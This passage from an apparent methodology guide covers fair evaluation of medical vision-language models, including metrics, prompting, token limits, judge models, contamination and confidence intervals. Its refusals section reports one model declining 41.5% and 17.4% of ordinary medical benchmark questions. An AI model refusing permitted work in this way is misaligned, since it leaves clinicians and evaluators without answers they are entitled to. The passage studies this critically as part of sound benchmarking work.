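Of the common metrics Opitz analyses, only balanced accuracy has all five properties he looks for. Two of these are that the score doesn't depend on the mix of patients and that it never rises when a model makes an additional mistake. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the metric for choosing language models that grade other models' answers, partly because a few errors on a common class can change macro-F1 sharply. But balanced accuracy can hide false alarms, as it does for Model B with 9,000 moles. In a two-class test it also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and Van Calster and colleagues write that the two almost never matter equally in medicine.

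The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between the answers and the true diagnoses. It is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for guessing. With several classes,

MCC = (accuracy − Σpᵢbᵢ) / √((1 − Σpᵢ²)(1 − Σbᵢ²)),

where pᵢ is the share of cases that belong to class *i* and bᵢ is the share of answers that name it. MCC takes true negatives into account: in Baygin and colleagues' example, it rises from −0.10 to 0.90 as the true negatives increase from none to 10,000. But it depends on prevalence about as much as macro-F1 does. For the three mixes of patients above, Model B's MCC is 0.66, 0.53 and 0.22. It is undefined for a constant answer such as Model A's. Opitz also shows that an additional mistake can sometimes raise it.

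Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's answers would do more good than harm. It requires a threshold probability *t*, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would biopsy a lesion with a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. With N patients,

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. The table uses the 10% threshold.

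| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Specific" test | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| "Sensitive" test | 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| "Highly sensitive" test | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| "Extremely sensitive" test | 99% | 47% | 0.48 | 0.151 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.111 |

The test with the highest F1 is no better than doing a biopsy on everyone. Per 10,000 patients, the "extremely sensitive" test finds 780 more cancers than the "specific" one and leads to 3,440 more unnecessary biopsies. That is 4.4 unnecessary biopsies per additional cancer, well below the limit of nine. Giving recall more weight in the F-score doesn't solve the problem. F3, in which recall is three times as important as precision, ranks the tests correctly here, but the best test no longer has the highest F3 when prevalence falls to 12.5%.

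For the skin models, one useful decision to study is whether to biopsy a lesion. Model B flags 80 of the 100 cancers and 90 moles, so its net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.08 − 0.09 / 9 = 0.07, equivalent to finding seven cancers per 100 patients with no false alarms. Model A scores zero, as does biopsying everyone. But with 9,000 moles, Model B's net benefit is slightly negative. Neither balanced accuracy nor macro-F1 can show that a clinic with that threshold would then do better to biopsy nobody than to follow the model.

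Net benefit is limited to one yes-or-no decision at a time, so a benchmark with five diagnoses may need several calculations. Doctors also disagree about thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for using it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. A decision curve deals with this by plotting net benefit over the whole range. The benchmark's mix of patients also has to match the clinic's, which it rarely does.

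### Scores that need probabilities

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on prevalence or on a threshold, but evaluators can't calculate it from a single written answer to each question. A model's stated confidence can be misleading, as it was with Llama 3.2. Evaluators can instead ask each question 20 times and use the share of "yes" answers as a score, but this takes 20 times as much compute and the score moves only in steps of 5 percentage points.

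AUC also measures only the order of the probabilities. If ADNEX divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUC would still be 0.91, but doctors who relied on it would stop recommending extensive surgery even to women who almost certainly had cancer. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, reveals this error. Among the 894 women in a validation study, 23% more had cancer than ADNEX's probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot to a single number because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones.

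Sensitivity at a fixed specificity is easier to explain to doctors. The evaluator chooses a cut-off that gives, say, 90% specificity on separate data, then measures sensitivity on the test set. This compares models at a similar specificity, whereas their written answers balance misses and false alarms differently. Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum levels of this kind because the right level depends on prevalence and the costs of mistakes. But maximizing F1 can be a worse way to choose a cut-off. Baygin and colleagues simulated a test in which a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of five rules for choosing the cut-off, maximizing F1 had the highest cost, at 473.5 per 1,000 cases, compared with 274 for requiring a sensitivity of at least 95%.

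### Whether to keep F1

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures by two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the true probabilities. Second, it should either reflect statistical performance alone or correctly account for the harm of mistakes. F1 is the only measure that fails both. They also reject class imbalance as a reason to use F1, because how rare a disease is doesn't determine how bad it is to miss.

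They illustrate the first criterion by correcting ADNEX's probabilities, which were too low. The strictly proper measures improved, but F1 and nearly all the other summary measures based on a cut-off got worse. The corrected model flagged more women at the 10% threshold, so it caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the *Lancet Digital Health* version of this work, recommends AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Of these, only net benefit can be calculated from a vision-language model's written answers.

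*Metrics reloaded*, whose 73 experts include Van Calster, is less strict. For classifying whole images, it recommends a score across all classes, such as expected cost, balanced accuracy or MCC, and a separate score for each class, which can be an F-score. It also recommends AUC by default, and calibration if users will rely on the probabilities.

Other researchers still recommend F1 for imbalanced data. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, calls F1 and MCC "particularly important" for such data. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* cites a study of prenatal screening for trisomy (an extra chromosome), in which standard screening had high accuracy and AUC despite poor sensitivity. This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy and AUC, but it only weakly supports using F1, since reporting sensitivity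 would have revealed the problem directly.

Opitz makes a better case for macro-F1. The metric rewards models that do well on every class and give each answer about as often as it is the correct one, so it is a reasonable way to look for a good all-round classifier. A general benchmark also has no single clinical decision from which to derive a threshold. Macro-F1 is therefore defensible for ranking models that answered the same questions from the same list of diagnoses, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a clinic should use the top-ranked model.

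### What to report

- The full confusion matrix for each model, or, if cases can have several labels, the four counts for each label. Most of the scores above can be recalculated from these.
- The macro-F1 formula, the list of classes it covers, and the treatment of empty classes and unlisted answers.
- Precision and recall for each class, with the number of cases.
- Plain and balanced accuracy beside macro-F1, with the scores of a constant answer.
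- AUC and a calibration plot for models that supply probabilities, with an explanation of how the evaluator obtained them.
- Net benefit over a range of thresholds agreed with clinicians, if the report recommends a model for a particular decision, and the prevalence it assumes.
- The score on each dataset and the weights behind any overall average.

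## Running open and proprietary models under equal conditions

A comparison can be unfair even when the metric is well chosen and both models receive the same questions. One model may run out of tokens, refuse to answer, or reply in a format that the scoring program can't read, and many open models were trained on the dataset that the test comes from. "Equal conditions" can mean the same settings for every model or the best settings for each, and that choice may change which model scores highest.

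### Prompts and worked examples

In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested two general open-weight models, Gemma and LLaVA, and their medical counterparts. They used four diagnostic tasks with 100 images each and asked about every image in six ways, with and without the instruction "Answer in one word". The table shows averages over all tasks and wordings. "Refused" includes any reply too vague to count as a yes or a no.

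| Model | Correct, one word | Refused, one word | Correct, free reply | Refused, free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45% | 22% | 45% | 20% |
| MedGemma | 68% | 1% | 36% | 38% |
| LLaVA | 58% | 0% | 17% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Med | 52% | 0% | 47% | 11% |

With the four-word instruction in the prompt, MedGemma beats its general counterpart by 23 points, but without it MedGemma loses by 9. LLaVA-Med shows the opposite pattern, losing to its general counterpart by 6 points with the instruction and winning by 30 without it. For both models, whether medical training appears to help therefore depends on whether the prompt includes the instruction.

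The order of the options also affects scores. MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia rose from 56% to 75% when "No Pneumonia" came first. LLaVA-Med's accuracy was exactly 50% with all six wordings, but this consistency didn't show that it was reliable. Its F1 was 0 for two wordings and 0.67 for the other four, which on a balanced set are the scores for answering "no" every time and "yes" every time.

Stronger models are less sensitive to wording, but still affected by it. PSF-Med (2026) asks yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several wordings. According to its leaderboard notes, the leading models gave different answers to 8.4% of the pairs of wordings on the 500 hardest questions from each of three datasets. For comparison, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* used four equivalent prompts and measured an agreement (kappa) of 0.391 for LLaVA 1.5 and 0.046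 for Janus-Pro, both open models.

A developer who refines a prompt on its own model and then uses it to test competitors' models gives its own model an advantage. For NeuroVLM-Bench, their benchmark of brain scans, Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues tried prompts on models from all the major families, using images outside the final test, and then fixed one wording for all 20 models. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* reran its test with nine other prompt formats, such as answering before explaining. The second approach requires more runs, but it shows whether the ranking holds when the prompt changes.

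Prompts can also include worked examples. In the final round of NeuroVLM-Bench, nine models diagnosed scans first without examples and then with the same 20, four for each class. These are the macro-F1 scores of seven of them:

| Model | No examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.564 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4o | 0.517 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.577 | 0.594 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.561 | 0.580 |
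| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.537 | 0.578 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.419 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.358 | 0.205 |

With examples, GPT-4o overtakes GPT-5 Chat, and MedGemma gains almost 14 points. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues write that MedGemma with examples outperforms Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but they compare it with those two models' scores without examples. Both score higher than MedGemma when all three have examples. MedGemma trails the best proprietary model by 0.158 when neither has examples, by 0.055 when both do, and by 0.020 when only MedGemma does.

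The same examples apparently worsened Qwen's predictions, and its F1 for both stroke and multiple sclerosis fell to zero. Evaluators can avoid penalizing such a model by using validation data to choose the number of examples for each model. The examples also raised GPT-4o's average price per scan from about half a cent to three cents.

### Preparing the images

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) shrinks any image with a side longer than 1,568 pixels. An X-ray 3,000 pixels wide would lose almost three quarters of its pixels, which hardly matters for detecting an enlarged heart but could hide a hairline fracture. A service may also shrink images after it receives them, so the evaluator should check the maker's image size limits as well as the size of the image sent.

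CT scans need more care because a typical scanner distinguishes 4,096 levels of density, while an ordinary picture file holds only 256 shades of grey. Squeezing the whole range into the picture puts 16 levels into each shade. If fresh blood is 25 levels denser than the brain around it, the two differ by only one or two shades. Radiologists therefore choose a window, a narrow range of densities to spread over all the shades. With a window 80 levels wide, the same blood differs from the brain by about 80 shades. A model given the full-range picture may miss a bleed that it would have found in the windowed one.

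D'Cunha and colleagues converted all of MMBU's images to a single format before testing, so every model received the same images. PSF-Med sets the brightness range of each X-ray from the distribution of that image's pixel values.

The number of slices is harder to equalize, since some models accept 85 and others far fewer. NeuroVLM-Bench gives every model a single slice. This treats the models equally but doesn't test whether a model would do better with the whole scan. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues think single slices partly explain the weak results on multiple sclerosis. An evaluator who has the resources for two runs could give every model the same input in the first run and the input its maker recommends in the second.

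### Reasoning and token limits

The same prompt can produce very different amounts of reasoning. NeuroVLM-Bench asks for six short fields, including the diagnosis, the type of scan and the model's confidence, which take about 100 tokens. GPT-5 Chat averaged 93 tokens per scan and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,135, presumably because it reasoned first. Gemini's macro-F1 was 0.016 higher, and it cost almost five times as much.

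PSF-Med's notes include results for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on and off. Accuracy was 63.8% and 61.2%, respectively, on the questions from MIMIC-CXR, 72.0% both times on PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, and 32.8% and 15.0% on VinDr-CXR. Every correct answer in the VinDr-CXR set is "yes", and Opus 5 said "yes" more often on all three datasets with reasoning on. This raises its VinDr-CXR score whether or not it reads the X-rays any better. GPT-5.6 Sol ran on its "low" reasoning setting, so neither Opus 5 result is an obvious match for it. A fair table lists each reasoning setting as a separate entry.

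Reasoning also counts toward the token limit. PSF-Med allowed Claude models 64 tokens and OpenAI's models 256. Kimi K3, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, always reasons before it answers and could not finish within 64 tokens, so it was also allowed 256. Even then, 9.8% of its answers on MIMIC-CXR were unreadable, usually because the limit cut them off.

### When an answer is unreadable

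PSF-Med leaves unreadable answers out of the score. On MIMIC-CXR, this removed 26 of Kimi K3's 500 questions, so its published accuracy of 66.9% is 317 correct answers out of 474. Opus 5 with reasoning had no questions removed and got 319 of 500 right.

| Treatment of the 26 questions | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 317 / 474 = 66.9% | 319 / 500 = 63.8% |
| Count them as wrong | 317 / 500 = 63.4% | 319 / 500 = 63.8% |
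| Assume half would be right | 330 / 500 = 66.0% | 319 / 500 = 63.8% |
| Assume all would be right | 343 / 500 = 68.6% | 319 / 500 = 63.8% |

Kimi K3 leads by 3 points under the first rule and trails slightly under the second. More generally, if a share *u* of the answers is unreadable, leaving them out multiplies the score by 1 / (1 − *u*). If a tenth of a model's answers are unreadable, its score rises by 11%.

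Leaving these questions out can skew the results if they aren't a random sample. According to PSF-Med's notes, the limit removed the questions that Kimi K3 reasoned about longest in the tests without images, and those are probably harder than average. When the evaluator's own limit caused the problem, the remedy is to raise it and rerun those questions. An answer that is still unreadable under a generous limit should count as wrong, because a clinic couldn't use it.

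The parser, the program that extracts the answer from a model's reply, also affects how many replies are readable. Yuan and colleagues tell models to put a single capital letter between answer tags. MMBU's parser accepts more formats. It looks for an answer field, then formatting tags, then a valid option label, and counts the reply as wrong if it finds none of them. The rules are fixed and involve no language model, so anyone who runs the parser on the same replies gets the same score.

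A strict output format can lower a good model's ranking. In the first round of NeuroVLM-Bench, only 87% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies followed the required format, and the rest counted as wrong. Claude scored 0.580 on micro-F1, below MedGemma 1.5 4B at 0.628. If each invalid reply counted as one ordinary mistake, Claude was right in about 67% of its valid replies and MedGemma in about 63%. The penalty is reasonable for software that feeds a hospital's records, which needs a valid format, but it makes the score a poor measure of which model reads brain scans better. Publishing the share of valid replies beside the score lets readers separate formatting from scan reading.

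### Refusals

Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 41.5% of their PathVQA questions and 17.4% of those from MedQA, a text-only set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its MedQA score was 79.7%, the lowest of four models, when refusals were counted as wrong, and 96.6%, the highest, when they were left out. GPT-5, which refused nothing, scored 96.0%.

Fable 5's 96.6% covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while GPT-5's 96.0% covers all 1,273. Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 36 wrong. On 215 of those 258 questions, the other three models were all correct, so GPT-5 must have been right on at least 179 (215 minus 36) of the questions that Fable 5 refused. GPT-5's score on the 1,051 questions that both models answered is therefore between 95.1% and 99.2%, and it may well have beaten Fable 5 there. The comparison also needs every model's score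 on the questions that none of them refused.

Anthropic's documentation describes a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 for blocked questions, but the interface listed Fable 5 as the source of all 1,945 refusals in the study. A hospital could set up the fallback itself. If the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused had been passed to Opus 4.8, the two models together would have scored between 93.8% and 97.2%, by the same arithmetic as above.

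Refusal rates vary widely between models and subjects. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four proprietary models in nine languages and measured refusal rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4, 0.03% for o4-mini and zero for Gemini-3-Flash. The wording of a question also affects refusals. When McLaughlin and colleagues asked Gemma directly whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, it answered 15 times correctly and once incorrectly, and refused 84 times. Its F1 was 93% with refusals excluded and 15% with them counted as wrong.

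*JMed48k* scores GPT-5 models' refusals when the image was missing in three ways: counting them as wrong, leaving them out, or filling them in with the accuracy each model achieved when forced to guess. Counting refusals as wrong suits a decision about whether to use a model as it stands. Filling them in comes closer to measuring what the model knows, but requires an extra run.

### Judging free text

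Exact rules work badly for scoring free-text answers. Okonkwo and colleagues accept a reply that matches the reference answer or overlaps with it as a string. This avoids relying on another model, but it can accept "no pneumonia" when the reference answer is "pneumonia". Most teams therefore use a language model to judge answers.

MMBU's judge is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. It receives only the reply and the reference answer, with instructions to check for differences such as "left" in place of "right" or a missing "not". D'Cunha and colleagues also tried Gemma4-31B and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges to see how much the choice mattered, but they don't report in the text how often the three agreed.

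In MMBU's later comparison, which gives the models more context, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and the judge was Sonnet 5, from the same maker. A judge might give higher scores to replies phrased like its own. That can't explain the whole result, because Opus 5.5 also scored highest on all four tasks with answer options, which don't use a judge.

The two MMBU comparisons also show how much the test procedure can affect a model's score. When choosing the right box around an object, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 in the main table, barely above random guessing at 0.172, and 0.488 in the later comparison. The two comparisons used different questions, prompts and metrics, and D'Cunha and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to the models alone.

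*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how well models judge medical answers. Three general practitioners chose the better of two replies in 1,026 cases, and 32 models did the same. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors 68.9% of the time, while off-the-shelf medical models agreed 51% to 58% of the time, and chance is about 50%. (The overall 52.1% reported for GPT-4o looks like a mistake, since its results for the 13 parts of the body average 56%.) These models are old, and choosing between two imperfect replies is harder than checking one against a reference. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a medical model is a good judge.

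A judge model has less room for error when its task is narrow. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, GPT-6 Astra judges only whether a reply states that a particular finding is present. It is not given the image or the name of the model that wrote the reply. Evaluators can test any judge by having two doctors grade a few hundred of the same replies without knowing which model wrote them. They should report the judge's errors separately for each model, because a judge that grades one model's style too strictly will distort the ranking even if its average error is small.

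### Tools, repeated runs and records

The same study gives every model tools for working with the image and an identical system prompt that calls the model "MedScope". The models the researchers trained are also named MedScope and, unlike the others, had presumably seen this prompt many times. The study also includes a plain prompt without tools, which helps to separate skill at the task from familiarity with the set-up.

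MMBU's leaderboard allows one attempt and no tools. Web access should be off in most comparisons, because many test sets, including part of MMBU, are online with their answers. An evaluator choosing a product that doctors will use with web search can test it with search on, using unpublished cases.

Running the same model twice can give different answers. PSF-Med repeated its MIMIC-CXR test with GPT-5 mini, and 92.5% of the answers stayed the same. Accuracy was 68.1% the first time and 66.7% the second. The test was not repeated with the other models, so the stability of their answers is unknown. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, to zero.

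Some errors are clerical. In PSF-Med's file of 5 August 2026, answers from GPT-5 mini appeared under the name of GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainers corrected this two days later. The two models behave differently. On the VinDr-CXR questions, where "yes" is always correct, GPT-5 mini said "yes" 4.2% of the time and Sol 35.8%. PSF-Med's notes also disclose that earlier scripts had recorded "yes" as the correct answer to every question. Few evaluators publish their mistakes, and other leaderboards may contain similar ones that nobody has noticed. Such errors are much easier to find if evaluators save the raw reply, the reason the model stopped writing, and the model name that the service returns. The name should include the snapshot, which is the dated version of a proprietary model.

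### Trained on the dataset or meeting it for the first time

The largest asymmetry, which identical prompts and limits can't remove, is that developers often train an open model on a dataset's training split and then compare it on the test split with a proprietary model that gets only the question. The comparison of QoQ-Med with o4-mini has this asymmetry. The open model has learned which labels the dataset uses, how common each one is, how its annotators distinguished "mild" from "moderate", and what the hospital's images look like. On PathVQA, this kind of training raised the scores of both a general and a medical model by about 35 points.

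A hospital with thousands of labelled scans may want to know whether a small model trained on them would outperform a proprietary service on its next thousand. Training only the small model is still the right way to test this, but the result doesn't show which model would do better at a different hospital.

| Open model | Proprietary model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the dataset | Zero-shot | The value of a specialized model for this task and this source of images |
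| Trained on the dataset | Given worked examples | The same, with less of the gap due to unfamiliar labels and formats |
| Zero-shot on an unseen dataset | Zero-shot on the same dataset | General ability to read such images |
| Trained on the dataset | Trained on the same data | How well each model learns the task |

Testing models on datasets they were not trained on is the best control when measuring general ability. MMBU leaves out datasets that developers often use for training. D'Cunha and colleagues compared medically adapted models with their base models on MMBU and on the older benchmarks PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. Every adapted model beat its base on the older benchmarks. On the corresponding parts of MMBU, only OctoMed, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL, clearly beat its base. MedGemma scored about the same as its base, and the Lingshu models scored lower than theirs.

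Training on the older benchmarks could explain this pattern, though D'Cunha and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The parser may also contribute. When classifying whole images with answer options, Lingshu-7B scored 0.150 on MMBU, below both its base model (0.249) and random guessing (0.199), which suggests that many of its replies probably contained no valid option.

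Evaluators also can't easily guarantee that a proprietary model wasn't trained on the test data, so "zero-shot" describes only how they ran the test. A hospital's own unpublished scans are less likely to have been in the training data of either open or proprietary models.

Giving the proprietary model worked examples is an easier control. The examples show which labels exist and roughly what each looks like. Twenty examples can't replace tens of thousands of training images, so any remaining gap between the models could still come from the training data. But if the gap closes, much of the open model's advantage was probably familiarity with the dataset.

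Training the open and proprietary models on the same data is the fairest approach, but it is often impossible. Some companies offer fine-tuning for some of their proprietary models, but a hospital has to upload its patients' images to use it. An evaluator who can't do this can at least fine-tune the open medical model and its base model on the same data, as in the PathVQA test of LLaVA-Med and LLaVA, to see how much the medical adaptation added.

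## Working out whether a difference could be chance

A model that gets 80 of 100 cases right might get 74 or 86 of the next 100, even under identical conditions, because the cases in a test are only a sample of those the evaluator could have used. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the score may be. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all the cases they could have used.

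### Intervals for accuracy and recall

Accuracy, recall and precision are proportions, so the Wilson interval works for all three. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 80 correct answers out of 100, this is (0.8 + 0.019 ± 1.96 × 0.041) / 1.038, or 71% to 87%.

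| Result | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 cases | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 800 of 1,000 cases | 80% | 77.4% to 82.4% |
| 21 of 30 melanomas (Model B) | 70% | 52.1% to 83.3% |

Ten times as many cases make the interval only about three times narrower. For recall, *n* is the number of cases with the disease, so Model B's recall for melanoma is very uncertain even though the test has 1,000 lesions. The CheXpert part of the benchmark used for QoQ-Med has only 225 test records, so an accuracy of 80% would have an interval from 74% to 85%.

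Many papers use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It fails for high scores on small tests. If a model gets 10 of 10 cases right, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated small samples and found that in some cases the simple formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value 60% of the time or less.

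Both formulas account only for the chance selection of test cases, not for wrong labels, contamination or a test that doesn't resemble clinical practice.

### Several images of one patient

The Wilson interval also assumes that the cases are independent, but X-rays of the same patient are not. If a model misreads one because of an unusual body shape, it will probably misread the others. The usual correction divides the number of images by 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the average number of images per patient and ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar a model's results are on images of the same patient. *HalluCXR* averages 3.9 images per patient. If ρ were 0.3, its 856 images would carry as much information as about 460 independent ones, and the interval would be 37% wider.

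The same problem arises when a benchmark has several questions about one image or text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. A standard error is a measure of uncertainty, about a quarter of the width of a 95% confidence interval. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled it, from 0.44 to 1.34.

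### A bootstrap for macro-F1

Macro-F1 is not a proportion. The denominator of each class's F1 includes how many times the model predicted that class, which varies from sample to sample, and macro-F1 gives 30 melanomas as much total weight as 900 nevi. *Deep Learning Based Automated COVID-19 Classification from Computed Tomography Images* (2021) nevertheless puts macro-F1 into the simple confidence interval formula for a proportion. For Model B, whose macro-F1 is 0.651, this would give an interval of 0.62 to 0.68.

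*Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) derives a proper formula, which gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.71, almost twice as wide. A bootstrap therefore isn't strictly necessary, but the formula needs large samples. In a simulation with 80% of the cases in one class, its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with 500 cases, 91% with 100 and 79% with 25. The formula also assumes that all cases are independent.

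The bootstrap avoids that assumption by drawing new samples of patients from the test set itself:

1. Group the images by patient, and keep each image's true diagnosis and the model's answer with it.
2. Draw patients at random until there are as many as in the original test, putting each one back after the draw. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Take all the images of the drawn patients, recount the true positives, false positives and false negatives for every class, and recompute each F1 and their average.
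4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results. With 1,000 of them, the 25th and the 975th are the ends of the 95% interval.

*BioLoom* (2026), which presents a biomedical vision-language model, resamples images instead and keeps each image's labels together. This accounts for correlation between an image's labels, but not between images of the same patient. If each patient has dozens of images, the evaluator should resample patients, then resample the images within each drawn patient. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, adding the second step raised the share of intervals containing the true value from 91.7% to 94.7%.

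A rare class can vanish from a resample. If 4 of 1,004 patients have Merkel cell carcinoma, about 1.8% of resamples will contain none of them, and with a single such patient the figure is 37%. If the model never gives that answer in the resample either, F1 for the class is undefined. There are several ways to deal with this:

- *RDMA* (2025), a study of finding rare diseases in health records, sets undefined scores to zero. For macro-F1, this would pull down the lower end of the interval.
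- Anglin discards resamples without a positive case. This makes little difference if there are few of them, and the evaluator can report how many.
- *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's detection, draws from each class separately, so the class sizes never change.

Drawing from each class separately suits a benchmark whose builders chose how many cases of each disease to include. If the patients were instead the next 1,000 to visit a clinic, the number of melanomas was partly due to chance, and holding it fixed would make Model B's interval about 12% too narrow.

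None of these methods can make up for having too few cases. If a model recognizes all four Merkel cell carcinomas, its recall is 100% in every resample that contains one, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for 4 of 4 is 51% to 100%.

Statistical software can turn the resampled scores into an interval in several ways. André, Heitz and colleagues compared these in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), using 12 medical classification tasks with 19 models each, and found the percentiles in step 5 the most robust overall. With percentiles, accuracy needed about 50 cases before its intervals were nearly as reliable as they should be, and balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. Most of the serious failures came from imbalanced test sets. Anglin proposes adding one imaginary true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative before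 resampling. In simulations with 10% positive cases, this brought intervals for a single F1 close to 95% reliability even with fewer than 100 cases. Ordinary percentiles rarely reached 90% at that size.

### Two models on the same cases

Suppose an open and a proprietary model answer the same 1,000 questions, each about a different patient, with these invented results:

| | Proprietary model right | Proprietary model wrong | Total |
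|---|---|---|---|
| Open model right | 740 | 80 | 820 |
| Open model wrong | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The open model's Wilson interval is 79.5% to 84.3% and the proprietary model's is 76.4% to 81.4%. They overlap, and a test that treated the two scores as coming from different patients would give a *p*-value of 0.09. (The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.)

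But both models had the same easy and hard cases, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. McNemar's test uses only the 130 cases where exactly one model was right. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one, so the split should be close to 65 and 65. The test statistic is

*z* = (80 − 50) / √(80 + 50) = 2.63,

which gives a *p*-value of 0.009. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the open model is probably better on cases like these, though perhaps by less than a point. If a hospital has decided that only a gain of 2 points would justify changing systems, this test is too small to settle the matter.

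The formula is less accurate when the models disagree on only a few cases. The traditional alternative treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and adds up the exact probabilities of splits at least as uneven as the one observed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found this exact test too cautious in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. If one model alone is right on 14 cases and the other alone is right on 5, the exact *p*-value is 0.064 and the mid-*p* value is 0.041.

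For macro-F1, the evaluator can use a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples patients, scores both models on each sample, and records the difference between their scores. The method in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* assumes that the two models' predictions are independent. This is rarely true when both models take the same test, and the assumption usually makes the interval for the difference too wide.

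### Repeated runs

GPT-5 mini's accuracy differed by 1.4 points between two runs of PSF-Med's test, so a rival that beat it by that much in one run might have been no better. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging each question's scores before calculating the standard error. Repetition reduces the randomness in the answers but not the luck of which questions are in the test, so four runs of 500 questions shouldn't be counted as 2,000 questions. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, two runs reduce the total variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

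Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. At zero, a model that would otherwise answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would be correct 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In this example, the total variance of a single run stays the same, but the evaluator can no longer reduce it by repeating the test. A temperature of zero is sensible if the clinic will also use it.

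### False winners

The more models an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that one of them wins by luck. If 20 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent mistakes, the best of them would score about 83% on a test of 500 cases. Real models share many mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

NeuroVLM-Bench compares 20 models, which make 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 190 pairs the threshold is 0.00026, so the *p*-value of 0.009 from the McNemar example would no longer count as evidence of a difference. It would count if the evaluator had chosen to test only that pair before seeing any results.

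Bonferroni's correction is very strict when there are thousands of tests. André and colleagues ran 3,078 tests and instead limited the expected share of false findings among those they reported. An evaluator who only wants to know how well the top-scoring model performs can choose it on one set of patients and measure its performance on another.

Comparing models on many datasets raises the same problem. Two equally good models tested on MMBU's 250 classification datasets would appear to differ on about 12 of them at the 5% level. A count of wins can still be informative. If ClinFusion were only as good as a single proprietary rival, it would win at least 13 of 16 independent benchmarks about 1% of the time. Its 13 wins are therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test cases, though they could still reflect a favourable choice of benchmarks or training on similar data.

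### What published papers report

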